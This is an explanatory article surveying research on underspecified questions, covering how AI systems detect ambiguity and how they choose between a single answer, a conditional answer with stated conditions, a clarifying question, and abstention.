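# Conditional answers to underspecified questions

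## What a conditional answer is and which questions call for one

A conditional answer gives two or more answers to a single question and states when each one holds. It suits underspecified questions, whose right answer depends on something the asker has not said. Chatbots and search assistants get a lot of these. They usually pick one meaning and answer that, which works if they guess correctly. If they guess wrong, the person gets a wrong answer, or a right answer to a question they did not ask, with no sign of doubt. A conditional answer may prevent this, but it is longer, and the reader has to work out which part applies, a task the system perhaps should have done.

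One example is the question "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" The University of Louisville, in Kentucky, has a men's team and a women's team. The men won the tournament of the NCAA (the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs most American college sport) in 1980, 1986 and 2013. But according to KCUR's *Louisville Must Vacate Its 2013 National Title After NCAA Upholds Ruling* (2018), the NCAA confirmed in February 2018 that Louisville had to vacate its records from 2011 to 2015. Louisville won the 2013 final on the court, but it no longer officially holds the title. The women lost in the final in 2009 and 2013. The count has not changed since 2018. WTOP's *NCAA Basketball Champions* (2026), which lists men's winners up to this year's tournament, has no later Louisville title and still puts an asterisk beside 2013.

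So the number is two, three or zero, depending on the reading. A reading is a complete way of taking the question, specific enough to have its own answer. Counting the 1948 NAIB and 1956 NIT titles, from two other national tournaments, could bring the total to five, but hardly anyone who asks today would mean that.

A system can reply to the question in five ways.

| Reply | What it does | Louisville example |
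|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Answers one reading and does not mention the others | "Three." |
| Stated assumption | Answers one reading and says which | "Counting the men's team and its vacated 2013 title, three." |
| Conditional answer | Answers several readings, each with its condition | "The men's team has two, or three if you count the 2013 title that the NCAA vacated. The women's team has none." |
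| Clarifying question | Asks the user which reading they mean, before or instead of answering | "Do you mean the men's team or the women's?" |
| Abstention | Declines to answer, or says that the question has no answer as it stands | "I can't say without knowing which titles you mean." |

A branch is a reading together with its answer, so the conditional answer here has three branches. It is 22 words long, while the single answer is one word. The clarifying question resolves only one of the two ambiguities. If the user replies "men's", the answer could still be two or three, and a follow-up about vacated titles would puzzle anyone who had never heard of the ruling.

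Sports sites answer this question differently. Shutts (2026), in *Louisville Cardinals*, gives the number of men's titles as 3 and does not mention that one was vacated. Shutts also says the tables are drawn from official records, but the official number is two. The sports site Saturday Down South answers "Three (sort of)", then explains that the NCAA recognises two and vacated the third. That is close to a conditional answer and takes about ten seconds to read.

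AI systems tend to give a single answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied deep research agents, which run many searches and then write up what they found. It gave them underspecified queries without any warning and sorted the responses by whether the agent missed the gap, noticed it and stated an assumption, or asked the user. Missing the gap was the most common outcome for every agent. Stating an assumption did not guarantee a better answer, since the assumption can be wrong, but it does let the user see the mistake. The study had no separate category for conditional answers.

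*Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) compares the options by what happens if the system misreads the question. It rates silently rewriting the user's question as high risk, a long answer that covers several readings as low risk, and a clarifying question as no risk. The last rating seems generous, because a user who wanted a quick number may leave.

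### Doubt about the question and doubt about the answer

People use "ambiguous" for several different problems, and a conditional answer solves only some of them.

Sometimes a word or name has more than one meaning. The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi if the asker means the country, and Atlanta if they mean the US state. Sometimes the words are clear but a fact about the asker is missing. The answer to "How much of this medicine can I take?" depends on the asker's age, because the right dose for an adult could harm a small child. And sometimes the question is clear but the system lacks the information to answer it.

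Missing facts about the asker are especially common in questions about rules. *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) collects questions about British public policy, each with a short description of the person asking. In one, Ann, whose husband has died, asks whether she can get a state payment towards the funeral. The answer is yes if she is arranging the funeral in the UK, but it may be no if another close relative of her husband is in work. Ann's description covers neither point. Adding one word is enough to clarify the Georgia question, but Sun and colleagues note that including every relevant condition in a question like Ann's is usually impractical.

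The system's own ignorance is a different matter. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate doubt about what the question means (they use the term "denotational uncertainty") from doubt about the answer once the meaning is fixed ("epistemic uncertainty"). For a question $q$, a possible answer $a$ and possible meanings $d$, they write

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q).$$

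In words: the probability of an answer is its probability under each meaning, weighted by how likely that meaning is.

Suppose half the people who ask how many titles Louisville has won mean the men's titles that the NCAA recognises, 30% mean every title the men won on the court, and 20% mean the women's titles. A system with complete, correct information about the history would put 50% on two, 30% on three and 20% on zero. Its best single answer is "two", which is wrong for half the askers. Now suppose someone asks specifically for the men's titles that the NCAA recognises, and a second system has unreliable information about the 2018 ruling, so it puts even odds on two and three. Both systems have 50% confidence in "two", but the first should spell out the readings, while the second should look up the ruling or abstain.

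A conditional answer takes the sum apart. It gives the answer for each $d$ and leaves the choice of $d$ to the reader, who usually knows it. Any error in $P(a \mid d)$ stays where it was, inside the branch. In fact there are more places for one to hide: if each branch is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a reply with three branches is right throughout only about 73% of the time. (A reader who needs just one branch still has a 90% chance of getting a correct one.)

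A conditional answer can be well structured and still contain an outdated branch, as an example from Tanjim and colleagues unintentionally shows. Their example of a well-built reply to the question of who has scored the most goals in world football names Ali Daei for the men's game and Christine Sinclair for the women's. The men's answer is out of date because Cristiano Ronaldo passed Daei's 109 international goals in September 2021, four years before the survey appeared.

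In practice, the two kinds of doubt are hard to tell apart from the outside. Cole and colleagues point out that current systems do not translate a question into an explicit formal meaning before answering it, so there is no intermediate step for checking whether the doubt is about the meaning or the facts.

### Common kinds of gap

Most of the examples below come from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), whose annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions people had typed into Google. The dates reflect what was current then.

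| Gap | Question | Answer under each reading |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | 1 October 2017 for season 16, 25 September 2016 for season 15 |
| Identity | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | 69.5 for the American football player Clay Matthews Jr., 91.5 for his son, Clay Matthews III |
| Version | Where does the new *Fallout* game take place? | Appalachia for *Fallout 76*, the Boston area for *Fallout 4* |
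| Scope | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25 without the bonus episode, 26 with it |
| Wording | In which season of *Grey's Anatomy* do Meredith and Derek get married? | Season 5 for the informal wedding, season 7 for the legal one |
| Place | When did we become a unified country? | 1871 for a German, 1861 for an Italian |

The Louisville question has a gap of identity (which team) and one of scope (whether a vacated title counts). Such combinations are common. Min and colleagues sorted 100 random items into their own categories and found that 39% were unclear about which event the asker meant, 27% about which property, 23% about which person or thing, 16% about the type of answer wanted and 13% about time. The shares add up to more than 100% because some items fit more than one category.

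Other researchers classify underspecified questions differently. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) has a category for unstated standards and preferences, as in a request for the best smartwatches of 2023 that does not say what "best" means. Tanjim and colleagues found that two earlier taxonomies put the same question, about Gwen Stacy's real name in a Spider-Man film, in unrelated categories. For someone writing a conditional answer, naming the missing detail matters more than labeling the question, because that detail becomes the condition.

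People leave the detail out partly from habit. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, argues that leaving things unsaid is efficient between people, who share a setting and a lot of background knowledge and can easily fill the gaps. A chatbot shares little of either with its user. When Huang put the unified-country question to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, it answered as if "we" meant the United States. People also leave details out because they are asking about things they do not know. Someone who has never heard of the 2018 ruling cannot say whether to count the vacated title, and advice about writing clearer questions will not change that. These askers seem to have the most to gain from a conditional answer, since it shows them that there was a choice to make.

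Many questions have several good answers but do not need a conditional one. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, propose that a question is ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under one interpretation. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true together. A question about how to organise a desk is also unambiguous, because one tip does not contradict another. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia. This test is a good way to decide when a reply needs an "if", but it is less reliable for recommendations. The best watch for a runner and the best watch for someone on a tight budget do not seem to be conflicting answers, but a person buying one watch has to choose between them.

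A question can also have too many readings for a conditional answer to cover. Lee and colleagues count fragments such as "what is the" as ambiguous, but nobody could list the possible completions. Some well-formed questions also have many readings, and the number per ambiguous question in the AmbigQA data runs from 2 to 46. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) dropped the 417 questions with more than six readings because they wanted annotators to fit all the readings of a question into one coherent passage. Six is a rough limit, chosen for feasibility and not tested on readers, and it is probably too high for someone reading on a phone.

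### From lists of answers to answers with conditions

Before 2020, work on open-domain question answering (answering factual questions from a large body of text such as Wikipedia) mostly assumed one correct answer per question. Min and colleagues dropped that assumption in AmbigQA, a task in which a system receives a question and returns a list of minimally reworded questions, each paired with its answer. For the release date of the first *Harry Potter* film, the answer is 4 November 2001 if the rewording adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and 16 November 2001 if it adds "in cinemas". Their dataset, AmbigNQ, covers 14,042 questions. They preferred this format to clarifying questions because the user gets a complete answer at once. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) favors clarifying questions and presents a dataset of 5,653 ambiguous questions,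 each with a clarifying question for the user.

Stelmakh and colleagues noticed that AmbigQA's lists of pairs leave out how the answers relate. "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two answers, Charles X and Louis-Philippe, but the list omits the useful fact that a revolution that July replaced the first with the second. For ASQA, they trained 27 annotators to write a single passage per question. A good passage had to contain every valid short answer, explain where the ambiguity came from and how the answers relate, read fluently, and rest on Wikipedia. The dataset has 6,316 questions, and its answers average 64.8 words, compared with 2.4 for the short answers in AmbigQA. Much of the difference is explanation that a reader may well want, but it gives an idea of how much text a full treatment of the readings can add.

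Neither dataset requires the writer to state a condition. That idea comes from *ConditionalQA* (Sun et al., 2021), which defines a conditional answer as an answer plus a list of conditions that must hold for it to be true. The task was too hard for the models of the time. The best combined scores for answers and conditions came from a model that never output any conditions. More recent work has applied the format to ordinary factual questions. For example, *CondAmbigQA* (2025) pairs the preconditions of each interpretation with the corresponding answer.

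### How common underspecified questions are

The most familiar figure for how many questions have more than one answer is "over half", from a 2020 study by Min and colleagues of NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. They found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions, 56% of the test questions and 47% of the training questions. They attribute the lower training figure to less effort spent looking for extra readings, since each training question had one annotator, while those in the other sets had two annotators and a validator.

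"Over half" is therefore an estimate of how many questions have a second defensible answer, not of how often a single answer would mislead someone. Hardly anyone who asks when *Harry Potter* came out wants the date of the London premiere. Lee and colleagues re-examined part of the data in 2026 and found that 206 questions that earlier work had flagged as ambiguous fail their conflict test. One is about where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its "different" answers are a peak, a state and a country that all contain the tree.

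Huang and colleagues made a broader estimate in February 2026 by running an automatic classifier over 3,824 questions from four standard benchmarks. The share it labelled as underspecified ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of research. The classifier agreed with existing labels 71% of the time on one test set and 77% on a smaller set that an expert had checked. The estimates are therefore rough, and false alarms alone could account for much of the TriviaQA figure. The classifier also mixes up the two kinds of doubt. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811, who is Franz Liszt. The classifier marked the question as underspecified because historians dispute what Liszt's father died of, which is doubt about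 the answer.

Still, many of the gaps they found look real. When Huang and colleagues had models rewrite the flagged questions to remove the gaps, GPT-4o's score on the flagged Google queries rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. The rewriting models could see the expected answer, so this is an upper bound, and GPT-4o is now an old model. On TriviaQA the gains were small or absent, as one would expect if few of its questions had a real gap. The question in their title, about the richest club in the championship, shows how a gap can lead to an error. The benchmark's expected answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City and was marked wrong, though its answer is reasonable if "the championship" means the English second division, called the Championship, in a season when Leicester played there.

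Outright broken queries appear to be much rarer. Lee and colleagues filtered 10.4 million search queries for signs of fragments and bad syntax, which left 124,000 candidates. They reviewed 6,336 of these and confirmed that 1,511 were broken. If that rate holds for the rest, about 0.3% of all the queries were broken, though the filter must have missed some.

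## Noticing that a question is underspecified

Before a system can answer conditionally, it has to notice that the question is underspecified. Researchers have tried asking a language model whether a question is ambiguous, sampling several answers to see if they conflict, and reading the model's internal activations. The results of each method also depend on things other than ambiguity, especially whether the model knows the answer. And a model that identifies a question as underspecified when asked to check will usually still answer it as if nothing were missing.

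### Asking the model outright

Older models were poor at noticing underspecification. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) used pairs of sentences such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash", and tested whether models rated the correct labels (underspecified, more specified) as more probable than the same labels swapped. GPT-2 XL scored 53%, Llama 2 65% and Mistral 7B 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Whole questions were harder. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-2-70B label questions from three datasets as ambiguous or clear, and the model was right between 47% and 54% of the time.

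In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,000 random AmbigQA questions. Annotators had labeled 575 of the questions ambiguous and 425 clear. The prompt defined ambiguity and asked for a verdict, an explanation and a list of readings. Eight of the ten models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also flagged 41% to 68% of the clear ones.

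| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged by mistake | Average accuracy on the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 51% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the last column, and none of the ten models scores above about 62%. Qwen2.5-14B flags clear questions almost as often as ambiguous ones. Some of the questions labeled clear may actually be ambiguous, since AmbigQA's annotators overlooked some readings. But GPT-4.1 also flagged 52% of the questions that annotators had rewritten to have a single meaning, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain most of the false alarms.

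A model can also correctly flag a question as underspecified but give the wrong reason. Compared with people, the models cited a shared name too often and unclear scope too rarely. A conditional answer based on the wrong reason could state the wrong condition.

Models also mistake complexity for ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested them on programming requirements and found that all of them struggled to tell ambiguous requirements from complex but well-defined ones. Claude 3.5 often caught more than 96% of the ambiguous requirements, but it also flagged many that were not ambiguous.

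Somewhat newer models do well when the prompt gives them a lot of help. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were close to perfect at finding inconsistent information and imprecise definitions in business tasks, but less consistent on other kinds of ambiguity. The prompt explained the kinds to look for and told the models to find exactly three ambiguities, the number planted in each task, so the test could not measure how often a model would report ambiguity in a clear task.

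### Comparing several answers

Sampling avoids the subject of ambiguity altogether. The system puts the same question to the model several times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are. A common measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$. If a model names Tbilisi as the capital of Georgia in five samples and Atlanta in the other five, the entropy is 1 bit. If all ten samples name the same city, it is 0.

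Ignorance produces the same spread. The system that put even odds on two and three Louisville titles because its information about the 2018 ruling was unreliable would also score 1 bit, even though its question was clear.

Shi and colleagues measured how often a spread of answers is mistaken for ambiguity. They gave Llama-2-70B each question with some supporting text, asked several times for every plausible answer, and counted how often each answer came up. One question asked who sang "Climb Every Mountain" in the film of *The Sound of Music*. The model's answers included Rodgers and Hammerstein, who wrote the song, and a simple entropy rule classified the question as ambiguous because the answers varied. On ASQA, the rule raised false alarms on 32.1% of questions and missed real ambiguity in 7.0%. (These seem to be shares of all questions, since they add up to roughly the overall error rate.)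 A small classifier that learned which patterns of answers indicate ambiguity cut false alarms to 25.4% but missed ambiguity in 10.1%. It was 65% accurate on ASQA and 71% accurate on questions about short stories, which is better than asking the same model outright.

Grouping the answers can cause false alarms too. Shi and colleagues treated two answers as the same only if the text matched exactly, so "Rome" and "Italy" would count as a disagreement about where the Colosseum is.

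Sampling misses a gap when the model takes the same reading every time. A model that always assumes "we" means Americans will give the same year each time it is asked when "we" became a unified country, so the entropy will be 0. Some systems reword the question before each sample to draw out other readings. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that a model has to interpret a question to reword it, so it may write its default reading into every version. The paper instead proposes altering the question in a way that does not depend on understanding it.

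### Reading the activations

A language model converts a question into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it starts its reply. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. They used 400 questions of each kind for training and 1,000 of each for testing. On AmbigQA, the probe was right 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which of three small open models the activations came from. A probe that used only one number from each list (three for Llama 3.1 8B) did nearly as well.

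These scores are far higher than anything from prompting, but the test was probably easier. Each clear question was an ambiguous one rewritten to include the missing detail, so "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" A probe could score well by detecting the extra words. Zhang and colleagues also tried the smaller probes on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and the probes classed 88.7% to 98.5% of them as clear, but quiz questions also tend to be long and detailed. Short questions that need no extra detail, like many of the clear ones in Su and Cardie's sample, would be a harder test.

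Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the traces that ambiguity and ignorance leave. They built pairs of questions that share most of their wording. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without "2006". Another asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. For each kind of problem, they took the average activations over 64 questions that call for abstention and subtracted the average over their 64 answerable partners:

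$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{abstain}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{answer}}.$$

The result is a direction in activation space. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguity and for missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.163, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Random directions stayed within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap looks real but small.

Adding the ambiguity direction to a model's activations can make it abstain more often. When Itai and colleagues asked "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", the unaltered model wrongly answered that Senator Robert Dole introduced it in 1940, when he was a teenager. With the direction added, the model asked which bill they meant. But adding the direction also made the model abstain more often on clear questions, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often on questions about invented things.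 A developer who subtracted the direction to prevent needless clarifying questions might therefore get more made-up answers.

The study also found that, in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, questions about real and invented things formed fairly distinct groups, while ambiguous and clear questions did not. This gives some reason to doubt the high probe scores, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different models and measures.

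### Spotting a gap and answering anyway

Su and Cardie also gave the same models their 1,000 questions as ordinary questions. A judge model, GPT-5 nano, marked whether each reply refused, asked a clarifying question or gave an answer. More than 95% of replies typically contained an answer, and 80% to 95% contained only an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions but also on 5.4% of the clear ones. The other models almost never asked.

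Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". The "not showing" part is well supported and fits earlier work. Wildenburg and colleagues found that models that could pick out underspecified sentences when prompted showed little uncertainty when interpreting them. The evidence for "knowing" is weaker, because the same models also flagged many clear questions as underspecified.

The 80% to 95% figures probably also overstate how many replies were single answers, because the judge had no category for a reply that gives several readings without asking a question. It would count "Two, or three if you count the vacated title" as "only answered", just like "Three." The figures are therefore an upper limit on single answers. Some of them are also inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, the judge found an answer in 99.5% of replies, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals, so at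 least 99.2% should have been labelled "only answered", but the reported figure is 91.7%. The judge may have withheld the label from replies with several answers or many caveats, or simply made mistakes. Su and Cardie also encouraged short replies by asking the models to answer directly and scoring them against reference answers.

The judge in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* sorted replies into finer categories, including one for replies that state one or more assumptions or interpretations before answering. That category should include most conditional answers, but it would not separate them from replies that state a single assumption.

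Retrieved documents made clarifying questions even rarer. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the share of ambiguous questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, while the models' average answer accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%. Su and Cardie think that a relevant passage acts as a sign that the question is answerable. Their test of asking models outright whether a question was ambiguous supports this. With passages, GPT-4o's accuracy on this test rose by 26 points for clear questions and fell by 18 for ambiguous ones, and six of the ten models got worse at flagging ambiguity. A model that searched the passages for other readings should have got better at it. Su and Cardie did not test the explanation directly by comparing passages about one reading with passages about several. If they are right, search assistants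 are especially likely to miss ambiguity, because the top results may all be about the most popular reading.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Su and Cardie's text names Claude 3.5 models, but an appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models, so it is unclear which ones they ran. Results on newer models are mixed. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) removed details from complete requests to make two sets of vague ones, and found that Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question on only 1.6% of one set and 2.0% of the other. Two annotators would have asked on at least 96% of a sample, but they saw the complete request next to the vague one, which makes missing details easy to spot.

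Agents on long tasks seem to ask clarifying questions more often. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Most first questions came when the agent was between a quarter and halfway through the task, so it may already have done work based on the wrong reading.

A high abstention rate is not good evidence that a model has noticed a problem. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested how eight recent models handle missing answers, rather than underspecified questions, using multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average.

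### Training models to stop

Su and Cardie suspect that training is partly to blame, because it rewards replies that people rate as helpful and does little to encourage saying that information is missing. Two projects in 2026 changed the reward for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models often mentioned missing information in their working but did not abstain in their final reply. They trained two models to begin with a verdict on whether the question is answerable and to stop there if it is not. They first used 1,091 worked examples, then reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and earns points for good ones. Abstaining on an underspecified question earned 1 point and answering it earned 0. On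 a complete question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstention −1. A response earned another point if it acted on its own verdict, plus a reward for following the format. The length of a failed response could raise or lower its score by at most 0.1.

| Model | Version | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
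| | Told to check for gaps | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | Trained | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| | Told to check for gaps | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| | Trained | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Training almost eliminated the cases where a model identified missing information but answered anyway. For Qwen, prompting the model to check for missing information produced most of the gain without training. Each trained version comes from a single run, so small differences may not be meaningful.

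This method does not allow conditional answers. Gu and colleagues call a question underspecified whenever its text does not support exactly one answer, so a system should abstain when a question has two good answers, just as it should when there are none. For example, it would not answer a question about the capital of Georgia, which could be Tbilisi or Atlanta.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compares reasoning models with people. The questions came from QuestBench, which removes one fact from school maths problems, and AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Besides underspecified questions, AbstentionBench covers false premises, outdated facts and answers that nobody knows, so a good overall score on it does not prove that a model can notice when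 a question is underspecified.

In one study, the 83 people whose responses were analysed usually recognised when a question had no definite answer, and spent about as long on those questions as on answerable ones. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than the people did. The models typically identified the missing information in the first quarter of their working, but then kept going. When people did answer an unanswerable question, such as who the prime minister is, they might assume it was about their own country. Models were more likely to make up a plausible number.

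Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping sooner:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the response is right (including a correct abstention) and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the working, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information. A model that first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 and then correctly abstains scores about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12 and 0.63 if it continues to sentence 40.

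Across four small models, abstention improved by 14.7% according to the abstract, and by 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the results section. The models' working became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. A plain reward for being right also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 0.02, so the main benefit of the extra term seems to be shorter working. Tsvilodub and colleagues count hedging and clarifying questions as abstention, so the gains may include some replies close to conditional answers.

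### What a missed gap and a false alarm cost

A system that fails to notice a question is underspecified can give a confident wrong answer, which the user has no reason to check. If it instead treats a complete question as underspecified, the effect on the user depends on what it does next. If it abstains, it withholds an answer it could have given, as Gu and colleagues' trained models did on 5% to 8% of complete questions. If it asks for clarification, the user has to reply before getting an answer. If it answers conditionally, the user still gets the answer but has to read past an extra branch.

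*Beyond Correctness* (2026) measured both errors in agents that turn requests into database queries. Agents that submitted a query too early made many mistakes, and forcing them to ask more questions improved their performance a good deal. But when agents were told to ask ten questions, only 4.8 on average were about real ambiguities, while 2.9 were about things that did not matter and 1.8 were questions the user could not answer.

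A high rate of asking is therefore not enough to show that an agent asks at the right times. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to ask when asking would help asked on 85.6% of underspecified instructions and was right about whether to ask on 84% of all instructions. Other methods that asked about equally often sometimes differed a lot in how often they were right.

The number of false alarms also depends on how common underspecified questions are. With GPT-4.1's error rates, a system would flag 654 of Su and Cardie's 1,000 questions, and a third of those flags would be wrong. If only 16% of the 1,000 were underspecified, the share Huang and colleagues' classifier estimated for TriviaQA, the system would flag 121 underspecified questions and 435 clear ones. Nearly four in five of its conditional answers would then be unnecessary, and readers might start skipping the extra branches even when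 they need them.

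## Choosing between one answer, several conditional answers and a question back

When a system notices that a question is underspecified, it can give one answer, give several conditional answers or ask a question back. The best choice depends on how much each option improves accuracy and how much the user minds extra words or an extra turn.

### A price for words and a price for questions

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put these costs into one formula. They score a conversation as

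$$R = \text{acc} - \alpha\,n - \beta\,w.$$

Here acc is the accuracy of the user's final answer, from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of clarifying questions and $w$ is the number of words in the system's final reply. α and β are the penalties, in points of accuracy, for each question and each word. If β is 0.5, ten extra words are worth adding only if they raise expected accuracy by more than 5 points.

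In a hypothetical example, a single answer takes 10 words and has an expected accuracy of 70%. A conditional answer takes 30 words and has an expected accuracy of 95%, short of 100% because a branch may be wrong or missing. A clarifying question leads to a 10-word answer with an expected accuracy of 98%.

| Price of a word (β) | Price of a question (α) | Single answer | Conditional answer | Clarifying question |
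|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 65 | **80** | 73 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 65 | 80 | **88** |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 35 | **58** |
| 2 | 40 | **50** | 35 | 38 |

At β = 0.5, the conditional answer scores 15 points more than the single answer, and the system should ask a question only if the penalty for asking is below 13. At β = 2, the conditional answer's 20 extra words add 25 points but incur a 40-point penalty, so it is never the best reply. The system should then ask if the penalty for asking is below 28 and give a single answer if it is higher. In this example, the conditional answer is best when β is below 1.25 and α is above 3 + 20β, which describes people who read easily but would rather not reply.

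The Louisville question, which Berant and colleagues also use as an example, doesn't specify which team or whether a vacated title counts, and having two gaps changes the result. With the invented shares from earlier (50% for the men's recognised titles, 30% for all the men's titles and 20% for the women's), the one-word answer "Two" scores 50, while the 22-word conditional answer could score 100. Asking "men's or women's?" and then giving one number scores only 70, because people who count the vacated title still get the wrong number. Even with no penalty for asking, the conditional answer scores higher unless each extra word lowers the score by more than about 1.4 points. The system could also ask which team the user means and then give both counts to anyone who says "men's", a combination that Berant and colleagues allow.

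The formula doesn't penalize the words in a clarifying question, because β applies only to the final reply. It also scores a wrong answer 0, the same as no answer, so a confident error is penalized no more than admitting ignorance. A developer who wants to prevent confident errors could subtract, say, 50 points for each wrong answer. In the first example, that would widen the conditional answer's lead in accuracy over the single answer from 25 points to 37.5, and the conditional answer would be worth its length until the penalty per word reached nearly 1.9 points.

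### Training a model to follow the prices

Telling a model in the prompt how heavily questions and words are penalized is not enough to make it use fewer of them, at least if the model is small. When Berant and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, it asked more often on AmbigQA as the penalty for questions rose and gave more conditional answers as the penalty for words rose.

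Training then used self-play, in which two copies of a model talk to each other. One copy simulates the user and receives the question and a randomly chosen reading of it. The other copy is the assistant, which receives the question and the two penalties but not the reading. The assistant can give a single answer or a conditional answer, either immediately or after one clarifying question. The simulator then picks out the final answer from the assistant's reply, and the formula scores the conversation.

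The training used 192 of these conversations per question. For each question and pair of penalties, the procedure averages each course of action's score across all readings and selects the course with the highest average. For each reading, it then keeps the best conversation that followed this course, and trains the assistant on its own turns in those conversations. Berant and colleagues ran three rounds, each starting from the previous round's model.

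The averaging should stop the model from learning from lucky guesses. If the simulator happens to pick the men's recognised titles, the one-word answer "Two" gets full marks, although it would be wrong for half the people who ask. Without the averaging, the mean score on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions after one round was −11.5 instead of 2.0. But accuracy was about a point higher without it, so the lower score must have come from longer replies or more questions, not from guessing. On a second dataset, the averaging made little difference.

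That dataset, PACIFIC, has questions about companies' financial reports, which only the assistant can see. One user asks for the net carrying amount of long-term debt, but the report gives about $207 million for 2019 and $256 million for 2018. In AmbigQA, by contrast, the model has to answer from memory. The table below gives results for the ambiguous questions in both datasets.

| Policy | AmbigQA accuracy | AmbigQA score after costs | PACIFIC accuracy | PACIFIC score after costs |
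|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give a single answer | 14.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 | 42.4 |
| Always give a conditional answer | 15.7 | −46.5 | 54.6 | −21.4 |
| Always ask, then give a single answer | 16.3 | −9.6 | 62.7 | 45.5 |
| Trained to follow the prices | 19.9 | 6.6 | 65.7 | 54.3 |

Accuracy here is F1, which measures how many words the user's final answer shares with the expected one. The scores after penalties are averages over settings that deduct 0, 2 or 20 points per question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points per word. The 5-point word penalty explains most of the large negative scores, because it deducts 150 points for a 30-word reply, more than any gain in accuracy could offset.

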